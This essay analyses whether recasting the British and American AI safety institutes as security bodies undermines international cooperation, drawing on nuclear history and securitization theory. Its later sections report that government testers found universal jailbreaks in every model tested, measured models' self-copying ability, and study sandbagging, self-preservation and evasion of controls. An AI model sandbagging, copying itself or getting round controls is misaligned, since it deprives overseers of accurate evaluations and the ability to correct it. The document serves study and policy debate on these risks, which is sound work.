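Hardly anyone has made this whole argument in print. British civil-society groups criticised the first renaming mostly for what it meant for people in Britain. Scholars who apply securitization theory to AI have mostly studied official language, and writers who mention Chernobyl usually draw a different lesson from it. The four premises therefore combine claims from people who might not accept each other's conclusions.

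### What writers on AI take from Chernobyl

People who mention Chernobyl in debates about AI usually mean that safety work should not wait for a disaster. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that speakers at a technology conference in Singapore made this argument. An article in Just Security comes closer to the reversal argument, because it mentions Chernobyl while criticising reported plans to dismantle the US AI Safety Institute. But it warns that a large AI accident would turn the public against the technology and leave the United States "trailing global competitors". It treats safety as a way to beat rivals, which hardly supports the idea that they should work together.

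Chatham House (2026), a British think tank on international affairs, argues that Chernobyl "catalysed agreement on international nuclear safety norms" and that a crisis might do the same for AI. If so, the accident itself was the main cause of that agreement, and the name of an institute may matter little until a comparable AI crisis happens.

Other nuclear comparisons are far more common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites works on the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, on arms control and on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The closest match for the claim about shared technical risks is *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary by Campos and Touzet for the defence think tank RUSI. It cites an earlier precedent, the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments exchanged knowledge about civilian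 nuclear power at the height of the Cold War. Campos and Touzet argue that bringing technical people together to discuss civilian benefits also led to productive talks on military risks.

### Why a shared technical risk might be easier for rivals

If the danger is a faulty part, as in a reactor, every government that uses the part benefits from fixing it, and none has to admit to hostile plans. Repeated contact can also build up institutions. Hecker (2026), who has long experience in the American nuclear weapons complex, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China developed a modern nuclear regulatory system through its work with the United States.

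If the danger is an enemy, a government also has to ask who gains more from cooperating. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Joseph Grieco expressed it in 1988 as U = V − k(W − V), where U is how much a government values cooperating, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the partner gaining more. Suppose that sharing a test method is worth 5 to Britain and 8 to China. If k is 0, U is 5 and Britain shares. If k is 2, U is 5 − 2 × (8 − 5) = −1 and Britain keeps the method to itself, although sharing would have left it better off.

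Cooperation on reactor safety carried little strategic risk, because a safer Soviet power station gave Moscow little advantage. Cooperation on AI safety is harder, because a good way to measure a dangerous ability can also help a developer improve it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) takes such risks seriously and aims to help governments manage them while still benefiting from joint research. It also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification, a subject central to their military rivalry.

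In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) give the fullest application of securitization theory to this question. They coded 25 American texts by officials, technical experts and journalists, and found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. One is to name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. The other is to describe diffuse risks and call for precaution through ordinary regulation, which resembles Corry's idea of riskification.

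Two government documents illustrate the contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3% of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6% concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3% concerned regulation and 10.7% concerned militarization. The report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the language of risk is more compatible with cooperation between countries.

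They measured vocabulary, though, not cooperation, and a commission on national security will naturally write about military matters. They rely partly on Nathan Sears for the link to cooperation. His 2023 doctoral thesis examined attempts to persuade great powers to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons as threats to all humanity. Sears found that these attempts failed mainly because governments put their own power and security first. This supports the claim that rivalry hinders cooperation, but it is weaker evidence on whether technical language helps, since the treaties after Chernobyl avoided talk of human survival.

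Hecker's history also contains the best objection to this premise. American and Chinese scientists could resume work together because political relations had already changed. President Nixon had gone to Beijing in 1972, and both governments wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The cooperation then extended to nuclear security, led by American weapons laboratories. The two countries jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago, according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear dangers. Strategic competition has since disrupted the official work there, while unofficial meetings of experts continue. So the two governments cooperated under the name of security, and stopped when relations worsened even though the name had not changed.

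Guo and Zhang (2026) raise a different doubt in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They analysed which words occur close together in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China. The word most strongly associated with safety was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability". They argue that coordination fails because governments use the same words for different things. The result partly reflects the choice of documents, since the European ones include a law on product certification, but it suggests that governments agreed less on what "safety" meant than they seemed to, even before any of them dropped the word.

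A fair test of the new framing's effect needs a period in which the framing changed but relations between the rivals did not. The closest available comparison is between what Western and Chinese testers did together in 2023 and 2024, when the institutes all spoke of safety, and what they did together afterwards. If they did little together in the first period, there was little cooperation for the new framing to undo.

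### How far the new mandates are about national security

Critics could quote Kyle's own statements. Before the Munich speech, he promised in a statement to Axios (2025) to safeguard "the national security of our country and our allies". *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the announcement by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, links the new name to a wider tendency to see technology as a form of national power. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, describes a "sharp turn" in the policy of a country that had helped to build consensus for the first treaty on AI.

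*Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of a model's behaviour can prove, also cites the names of the international AI summits, whose emphasis went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It interprets all these changes as a shift away from checking for catastrophic risks before a model's release, but acknowledges that each had an independent cause. The change to "Impact" is also a move away from safety but not towards security.

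The premise fits the American mandate of June 2025 much better than the British one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's duties towards adversaries' systems count as language of threat by the indicators that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use. Britain's new priorities were mostly crimes, along with weapons that almost every government wants to keep from terrorists. Protecting people from criminals does not put Britain in competition with China. Because the word "security" covers both kinds of work, the British change looks more hostile than it is.

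Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected at the time that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." He said safety and security "go hand in hand", since nobody is secure if AI is unsafe. The name may also matter less abroad. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer technical terms in Chinese, uses the British renaming to show Chinese engineers that the two English words differ in meaning.

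The institutes' spending, staff and choice of tests are better evidence on this than ministers' speeches. If the British institute kept as many people working on loss of control as before, the premise is false for Britain, despite the institute's new name. For the American institute, the relevant evidence is how its testing is divided between foreign and American models.

### What a security mandate can do to an institute

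Classification is the most direct mechanism. When an institute uses secret intelligence to design a test, or finds something that a hostile state could use, officials may classify the result. Only people with a security clearance can then read it, and foreign partners need an agreement between governments to receive it. This prevents outside scientists from checking the finding and companies in other countries from acting on it. Allies usually have such agreements already, so an institute that classifies more of its work will tend to share mainly with allies, even if nobody there intended to exclude others.

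Control can also shift to defence and intelligence agencies when an institute depends on them for expertise or access, because it then has to take their wishes into account. The agencies may have good reasons to keep a weakness secret, such as wanting to exploit it, whereas an engineer at a civilian institute who finds the same weakness mainly wants it repaired.

The AI Now Institute is an American research group critical of the AI industry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, took the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the British institute investigating the risks, which include cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries could extract sensitive training data. But Khlaaf warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security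 could give such systems a "clean chit" too early, and asked for independent testing, insulated from partnerships with industry.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related argument about military AI. It argues that safety and security failures interact, so a government that puts hostile threats above ordinary hazards will weaken its national security. For instance, a system with many weaknesses might cause a loss of human control or unlawful targeting, whether or not an attacker intended it. Both criticisms are about whether security policy will achieve its own aims, and neither depends on cooperation with China.

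The last mechanism is that a focus on security leaves out harms that have no attacker. Sunak had promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. After Kyle's department removed bias from the list, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, told The Independent (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such harms. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" and feared that the largest internet companies would be left to decide what data goes into AI models.

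The Center for AI Policy worried more about malfunction than bias. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The comparison was too pessimistic about Britain, where Kyle kept dangers from the models themselves in the institute's remit, but it describes the American mandate better.

The effect on rivals depends on which harm an institute stops working on. Britain and China had no obvious joint programme on biased software to lose. Bias may matter more to a country such as Kenya, a founding member of the network, whose citizens are more likely to use frontier models than to build them. A model that nobody can stop would endanger every country, so an institute that stopped working on loss of control would lose one of its best reasons to talk to a rival.

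Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells respond to all these mechanisms by arguing that measures taken for national security can also protect other countries. A government that fears biological attack may require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A government that wants to stop China from copying its companies' models may make those companies guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which also keeps the weights from criminals. They conclude that which threats a government addresses and which protective measures it takes matter more than whether it says it is protecting the nation or humanity. This is a good reply on outcomes, but it does little to rebut the claim about sharing, because a government can do all these things without telling anyone what its testers found.

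The institutes' publication records would help to settle whether the renamings reversed the path taken after Chernobyl. One could compare how much detail the institutes published before and after 2025, how long they took to publish it, and which foreign partners saw the results they held back.

### Who hears about a dangerous finding

Suppose a government institute tests a new model and finds that, once a user gets past the safeguards, the model can guide a beginner through a laboratory step in making a dangerous virus that used to require an expert. The institute now has a warning that models can do this, the method its testers used to find out, and the model's instructions. No responsible institute would publish the instructions, so the two mandates differ over the warning and the method.

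| Possible recipient | Institute with a safety mandate | Institute with a security mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Receives the full finding and repairs the safeguards | Receives the full finding and repairs the safeguards |
| Defence and intelligence agencies at home | Receive the warning, and details if they need them | Receive everything early and help decide who else hears |
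| Institutes in allied countries | Receive the warning and the method | Receive both, through classified channels |
| Institutes in other friendly countries | Receive the warning and the method | Receive a general warning, perhaps late |
| Chinese developers and officials | Receive the warning, and perhaps part of the method | Receive nothing directly |
| Outside scientists and the public | Read a report without the dangerous details | Read a short statement, or nothing |

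The case for reversal depends mainly on what the Chinese developers do. If one of them releases a similar model for anyone to download, people in every country will be able to use it, including the country whose institute did not disclose the problem. The developer could have tested for the problem before the release if anyone had told it.

The safety column describes an ideal that no institute has fully met. The British institute could always withhold risky findings, and the network began without China, so Chinese officials would probably have heard little about a virus under the old names either. The security column is also a little unfair, because a government that takes the finding seriously may tighten its controls on DNA orders, which would make an attack on people in China harder too.

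The two mandates differ more clearly over a finding that a model deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. Every developer needs this information, and a terrorist could do nothing with it. It resembles the faulty valve in a reactor, which engineers from rival countries could discuss freely. A safety institute would publish the finding, but officials with a security mandate might withhold it because it shows a weakness in a domestic product or reveals how their own testers work. Findings of this type are therefore the ones to track after 2025.

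### From narrower sharing to narrower cooperation

Even if the institutes now share less, the new names may not be the reason. In the same week that Kyle announced the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, so it was already stepping back from one international agreement. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, attributes the wider turn away from AI risks to the Trump administration's influence, competition between states, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success. If these causes produced both the new names and the weaker cooperation, changing the names back would not restore cooperation.

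Supporters of this view can reply that mandates outlast the politics that produced them. Clearances, classification rules and habits of reporting to intelligence agencies would remain after relations with China improved, and would slow any attempt to restart cooperation. This prediction seems plausible, but it is untested because relations have not yet improved.

National security can also be a reason to talk to a rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recall that states first dismantled their biological weapons programmes out of national interest and only later negotiated the convention that bans such weapons. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to nuclear-news' *US proposes AI alert system with China* (2026). The proposal resembles the 1986 notification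 treaty, and Bessent justified it by citing "common goals and common threats". It does not bind either government, but a working alert system would be strong evidence against the claim that security framing confines cooperation to allies.

The strongest evidence for that claim would be a joint test or exchange that included a country not allied with the United States and ended after an institute's mandate changed, with officials citing security as the reason. If cooperation instead shrank among allies, or shrank equally on subjects the renamings did not affect, the cause would be something else.

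## The view that a security mandate protects the work and helps cooperation

Defenders of the renamings make three claims. First, the institutes do the same work as before. Second, a security label kept them funded, and trusted by governments that dislike the word "safety". Third, rivals do work together on security when each fears the same outcome. Only the third claim directly contradicts the comparison with Chernobyl. For example, someone could accept that the British institute runs the same tests as before and still think it has become harder for a Chinese official to talk to.

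### The claim that the work continues

The speech that announced the new name, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, gives some support to Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle justified the security focus with results the institute had produced as the AI Safety Institute. Models had reached doctoral level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and testers had found ways past the safeguards of every model they tried. The institute was therefore already running the tests that a security institute would want. Kyle also kept loss of control among the institute's subjects, saying that it "must be avoided at all costs".

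Critics reply that Kyle's department removed bias from the remit on the day he promised continuity. They could also point to his statement in the same speech that the government could not publicly discuss the results of testing models from every country, but would "share them with our allies". An institute can run the same tests as before and share the results with fewer people, so Kyle's promise to continue the testing does not address the Chernobyl argument, which is mostly about sharing.

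### The claim that the label kept the institutes alive

At the Paris summit, three days before Kyle's speech, Vice-President Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. One explanation for this hostility, from the Center for AI Policy, was that some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, which the Center called a highly partisan issue. Having "safety" in its name made the American institute an easy target for a new administration.

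Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group led by Brad Carson, saw the American change of June 2025 as saving the institute's work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the group, MacKenzie quotes Carson welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson took the continuation as a sign of support from both parties, industry and the public, and noted that the centre would look at risks from domestic as well as foreign models. MacKenzie added that the government's work on evaluating AI had begun under the first Trump administration, and that the president's budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research.

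The statement makes the institute sound like a Trump project, probably on purpose. Carson then asked lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority, so the group had a reason to describe the change in terms Republicans could accept. The statement is good evidence of how the institute's supporters defended it, but weaker evidence of what the institute later did.

The claim also applies differently in each country. Neither American name contains "security", so if a security mandate protected the American institute, the protection came from its list of duties. The British government had not threatened to close its institute. But that institute depends on American companies for access to their models, and dropping "safety", a word the American government disliked, may have helped it keep that access. Nobody can show what would have happened to either institute under its old name.

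A more serious reply is that a security mandate may help the institutes survive but weaken the case for regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A choice with several reasonable answers becomes a question of national survival. AI companies have used this argument. When the American government asked for views on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

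If that is right, the politics that let an institute keep its staff and tests could also make governments less willing to act on the results. Defenders can correctly answer that neither institute gave up any power to regulate, because neither ever had it. But one purpose of a body that tests models is to give others grounds to act.

### Why a shared fear might be enough

The claim that a security mandate helps cooperation should hold when two governments fear the same disaster equally, because each then gains as much as the other from preventing it. In Joseph Grieco's equation, U = V − k(W − V), a government's utility (U) depends on its own gain (V), its partner's gain (W) and its sensitivity to the gap between them (k). When V equals W, the second term is zero and U equals V, whatever the value of k.

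Cooperation can fail when one side must give up more to prevent a disaster. Suppose that avoiding the disaster is worth 100 to both governments, but the leader in the technology must give up an advantage worth 60. Its gain falls to 40 while its rival's stays at 100. If k is 2, U is 40 − 2 × (100 − 40) = −80, and the leader refuses even though agreeing would have left it better off. The cooperation claim therefore depends on both sides sharing a fear and giving up about the same amount to address it.

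### Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to guard its weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. Neither had to give up any weapons. The two governments were cooperating on the risk of losing control of a dangerous technology, and they treated it entirely as a security matter. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl, fifteen years later, did not cover nuclear weapons.

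The first limits on weapons followed in May 1972. One treaty restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The two governments did not need good relations to agree. President Nixon signed both agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

Cold War rivals still needed a way to check that each side kept its agreements. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes AI institutions modelled on nuclear ones and recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections had held up earlier agreements. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other methods that each side could use without the other's help.

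The results were modest at first. SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The large cuts came later. A treaty signed in December 1987 led to the destruction of 2,692 shorter- and medium-range missiles by 1991 and allowed inspections of missile sites. The START treaty, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range weapons, by its own counting rules. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Gorbachev's change of policy and the end of the Cold War deserve much of the credit, so mutual fear explains the 1972 limits better than the later reductions.

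The convention banning biological weapons is the counterexample. It opened for signature in 1972 with no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding verification in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies would have the same worry about foreign inspectors.

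### Securing Soviet weapons after 1991

As the Soviet Union broke up, American politicians began to fear its weakness more than its strength. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed the law two weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2012). Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the programme over the next two years. Russia began to improve security at its weapons sites to keep bombs and the material to make them from terrorists and hostile states. New science centres in Russia and Ukraine helped employ former weapons scientists. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no nuclear warheads left.

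The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the part of the Pentagon that ran much of this work, kept a running count of the results. DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) includes these figures:

| Item | Number in about 1994 | Reduction by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
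| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |

Deactivating a warhead takes it out of service but does not dismantle it. Even so, few programmes between former enemies have removed so many weapons. The Department of Energy separately helped Russia guard and account for its nuclear material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

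Critics of the cooperation claim can point out that Russia in the 1990s was poor, wanted Western help and was hardly a rival. The programme's end is therefore a better test than its beginning. In October 2012, when Russia was about to let the original agreement lapse, The Moscow Times (2012) quoted Pyotr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center, who thought Moscow wanted agreements among several countries instead of help from one. He saw this as a success because, if Russia's leaders believed they no longer needed American support, the programme had done its job. The original programme in Russia ended in June 2013.

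Some joint work continued until Russia annexed Crimea. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reports that in December 2014 Russian officials told their American counterparts that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, would accept no more help with physical security at a number of sites. The projects were already winding down, but the events in Ukraine ended them abruptly. The cooperation stopped even though terrorists were still interested in Russian uranium and both countries still feared they would get it.

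### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

President Obama hosted a summit in Washington in April 2010 on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Forty-seven countries took part, including Russia and China. More summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Each government brought its own promises to the meetings, and the others could see whether it had kept them. Ukraine, for example, sent the last of its highly enriched uranium to Russia just before the Seoul summit.

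The summits' most lasting legal result was helping to bring into force a 2005 amendment to the 1979 convention on protecting nuclear material. The amendment extended the convention beyond international transport to material and plants inside each country, but too few governments had ratified it. After pressure at the summits, enough did so for it to come into force in May 2016, a month after the last meeting.

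Russia did not attend that meeting. It announced its decision in November 2014, arguing that the International Atomic Energy Agency should lead this work and that the summits gave their organisers too much influence. China attended all four summits.

Russia's relations with Washington worsened across the board after 2014, but some kinds of cooperation lasted longer than others. American help with guarding Russian nuclear sites ended, and Russia left the nuclear security summits. Yet under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty only in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also stayed in the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

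So the "security" label applied both to the cooperation that broke down quickly and to some that lasted. Reciprocity most likely explains the difference. New START limited the weapons each country aimed at the other, and both had something to lose if it ended. In threat reduction, one government helped the other, and a proud government could refuse help to make a point. For AI, mutual limits on dangerous systems would probably survive a dispute better than an American or British offer to advise other countries on testing.

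The United States and China have already made one small reciprocal agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* records that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. Neither side can check the other's compliance, though, and neither gave up much that it wanted.

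### Loss of control as a common enemy

People who frame an issue as a matter of security usually identify an enemy. In macrosecuritization, where the threat is to everyone's survival, that enemy could be an AI system that nobody can stop. Respected figures in Washington and Beijing would each have to persuade their own audiences that such a system posed this threat. Each government would then want the other to keep control of its systems, because an escape in one country would endanger both. Both would gain from exchanging warnings and setting limits they could verify.

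Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the technical texts they studied already presented humanity, not a state, as the thing to protect. Examples include the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, and a 2023 declaration from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The one-sentence declaration ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

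Supporters of this view also expect national interest to encourage cooperation, because an uncontrollable AI system threatens every government's monopoly on the use of force. Each government might start with its own agencies, which are easier to mobilize, and then seek foreign partners for whatever it cannot manage alone.

The objection is that talk of security tends to become talk of national security. Kyle's speech, for example, moved from a danger that would threaten every country to "serious risks to our country". Buzan and Wæver suggested that this happens because a nation has a clear "other" to define itself against and humanity does not. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, took superintelligence very seriously but treated the United States and the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the main threat. The same year, a commission that advises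 Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human abilities.

The historical basis for this objection is Nathan Sears's finding that great powers tend to put their own security first. According to the abstract in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied the attempt at international control of atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the biological weapons convention, and AI since 2014. The outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how strong competing domestic interests were, and what leaders believed about the threat.

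*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the atomic bomb, builds on Sears and adds that people may recognise a technology's danger too late. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that many scientists and politicians called for international control when the bomb was new, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, the United States and the Soviet Union had built their defences around the weapon, which made it very hard to give up. AI could follow the same course if the chance of disaster looks small in any one year and the profits look large.

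Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticize even successful appeals to humanity. They argue that the idea of security took its present form in the service of sovereign states and retains their habits of secrecy and emergency power. They fear that powerful countries would pursue their own interests in humanity's name. Unlike Sears's objection, theirs applies even if Washington and Beijing agree with each other.

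*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by still treating the nation as the thing to protect. It argues that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If rivals can steal the model weights, the race produces no lasting lead. If they cannot, a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose might attack before the project succeeds. On this reasoning, even a purely selfish American government should prefer agreed limits. The argument holds even if neither government cares about humanity, but only if leaders doubt that they can win, and Aschenbrenner's readers may have no such doubt.

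### Four institutions for frontier AI

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has worked out in detail what states might build if they accepted the national-security case. The paper dates from September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025. It starts from governments' fear that frontier models will help people to make cyber and biological weapons, and proposes four institutions:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Companies would notify their government before any training run above a set amount of computing power, at first 10²⁶ operations. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and regulators might have to approve both the training and the release. Companies would also have to protect their model weights. Belfield judged in 2024 that none could yet reliably stop organised criminals or insiders from stealing them.
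2. **An International AI Agency.** Modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would grow out of the network of institutes. It would set common standards, monitor whether countries kept to them and help more countries to benefit from AI. Inspections of data centres might come much later.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, it would bar members from selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. A registry would track the chips, and some might stop working without regular electronic approval.
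4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would share the cost of training the largest models. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter aircraft.

The plan depends on control over access to chips. Governments would accept oversight because refusing it would shut their companies out of frontier AI, and very few firms, all in the United States or allied countries, control the key steps in making the chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less effective if developers could build frontier models with far less computing power.

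Critics say that governments do not agree on the danger of AI the way they agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield answers that the main states already see a national-security problem and that the institutes' tests will supply the missing evidence. This plan gives the institutes a large role and assumes that governments will let each other see the results.

Belfield thinks that including China would reduce the risk of countries undercutting one another, but expects an agency of American allies without it, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", and agreements with adversaries come in the last of the project's five phases. A plan built on national security thus leads to cooperation among allies, as critics of the renamings predict.

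The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency from its founding in 1957, and they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The Secure Chips Agreement, by contrast, would begin with one side only. In that respect it is closer to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Belfield answers that American controls already deny China the best chips whatever China does, while the agreement would at least set conditions under which it could buy them again.

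## Did the British institute's work change after 2025?

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", and it mostly has not. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still tests whether models can help people make weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and it has expanded its work on loss of control. The main subject it dropped is bias, as Kyle had announced. However, Beaumont (2025), the institute's director at the end of 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* of "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name".

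### The plans of 2023 and 2025

The table sets the founding paper of November 2023 beside AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which dates from 2025.

| Planned in 2023 | Research agenda of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of help with cyber-crime, chemistry and biology | Cyber misuse and dual-use science | Kept |
| Tests of safeguards | Attacks on companies' safeguards, and research on better ones | Kept |
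| Loss of control: deception, self-copying, adapting to human intervention | Autonomous systems: similar abilities, plus what models tend to do unprompted | Kept and expanded |
| Persuasion, manipulation and psychological harm | Human influence: manipulation, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots | Kept |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Not among the six areas of risk | Dropped |
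| Effects on democracy and trust in institutions | Societal resilience: over-reliance on AI, disruption to jobs, failures in critical infrastructure | Changed |
| Basic research on safety | Research on safeguards, control and alignment | Kept |
| Voluntary exchange of information | The same, with a focus on British and American officials and security partners | Kept, with new priorities |
| No crime programme beyond cyber-crime | Criminal misuse | Added |

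The two names don't reliably describe the work on this list because the government also changed how it used the words. In 2023 DSIT defined AI safety as the prevention of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack. Under those definitions, testing whether a model helps terrorists was safety work, and "AI Security Institute" would describe only a small part of what AISI does.

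Apart from the changes on bias and crime, the clearest change is in who receives the results. DSIT planned to share findings, when it could do so safely, with other countries where companies would release the models. In 2025 AISI said it focused on the rest of the British government, the American government and "national security partners", while also engaging with the international network and many other governments. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer in the House of Lords, Lloyd (2026) said AISI worked "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on matters of mutual national security. Critics of the renaming predicted this order of priority. It does not prove that other countries learn less than they used to, because AISI still publishes much of its research.

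### Weapons, cyber-attacks and crime

AISI released the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its tests, in December 2025, ten months after the renaming. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
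| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts with doctorates in 2022 | Up to 60% above them |
| Simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% |

The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one of the tasks it rates as expert-level, which typically require more than ten years' experience. Models still did badly on realistic attacks with many stages.

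In biology, AISI also measured how much models help people. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. This is better evidence of danger than a high score on a quiz, although writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

Some safeguards improved. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get one model to answer harmful biology requests, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. But they found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. Protection was also often much weaker outside biology.

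The criminal misuse team was the most visible addition of February 2025, but it has the least public information about its work. AISI worked with other parts of government to write a large set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement. It put these requests to a range of models and used another model to grade the replies as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the tests used only text and a single message. The tests also measured whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would make a crime easier. The team planned to compare models' help with what people could find through an internet search.

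The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a full section on loss of control and none on criminal misuse. The crime team was new, and some of its work is probably too sensitive to publish. Still, the institute's 2025 publications do not show that work on crime had replaced work on safety.

### Loss of control and alignment

AISI planned to expand its study of what models tend to do unprompted. Its agenda includes tests of whether models try to preserve themselves, get round controls or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test.

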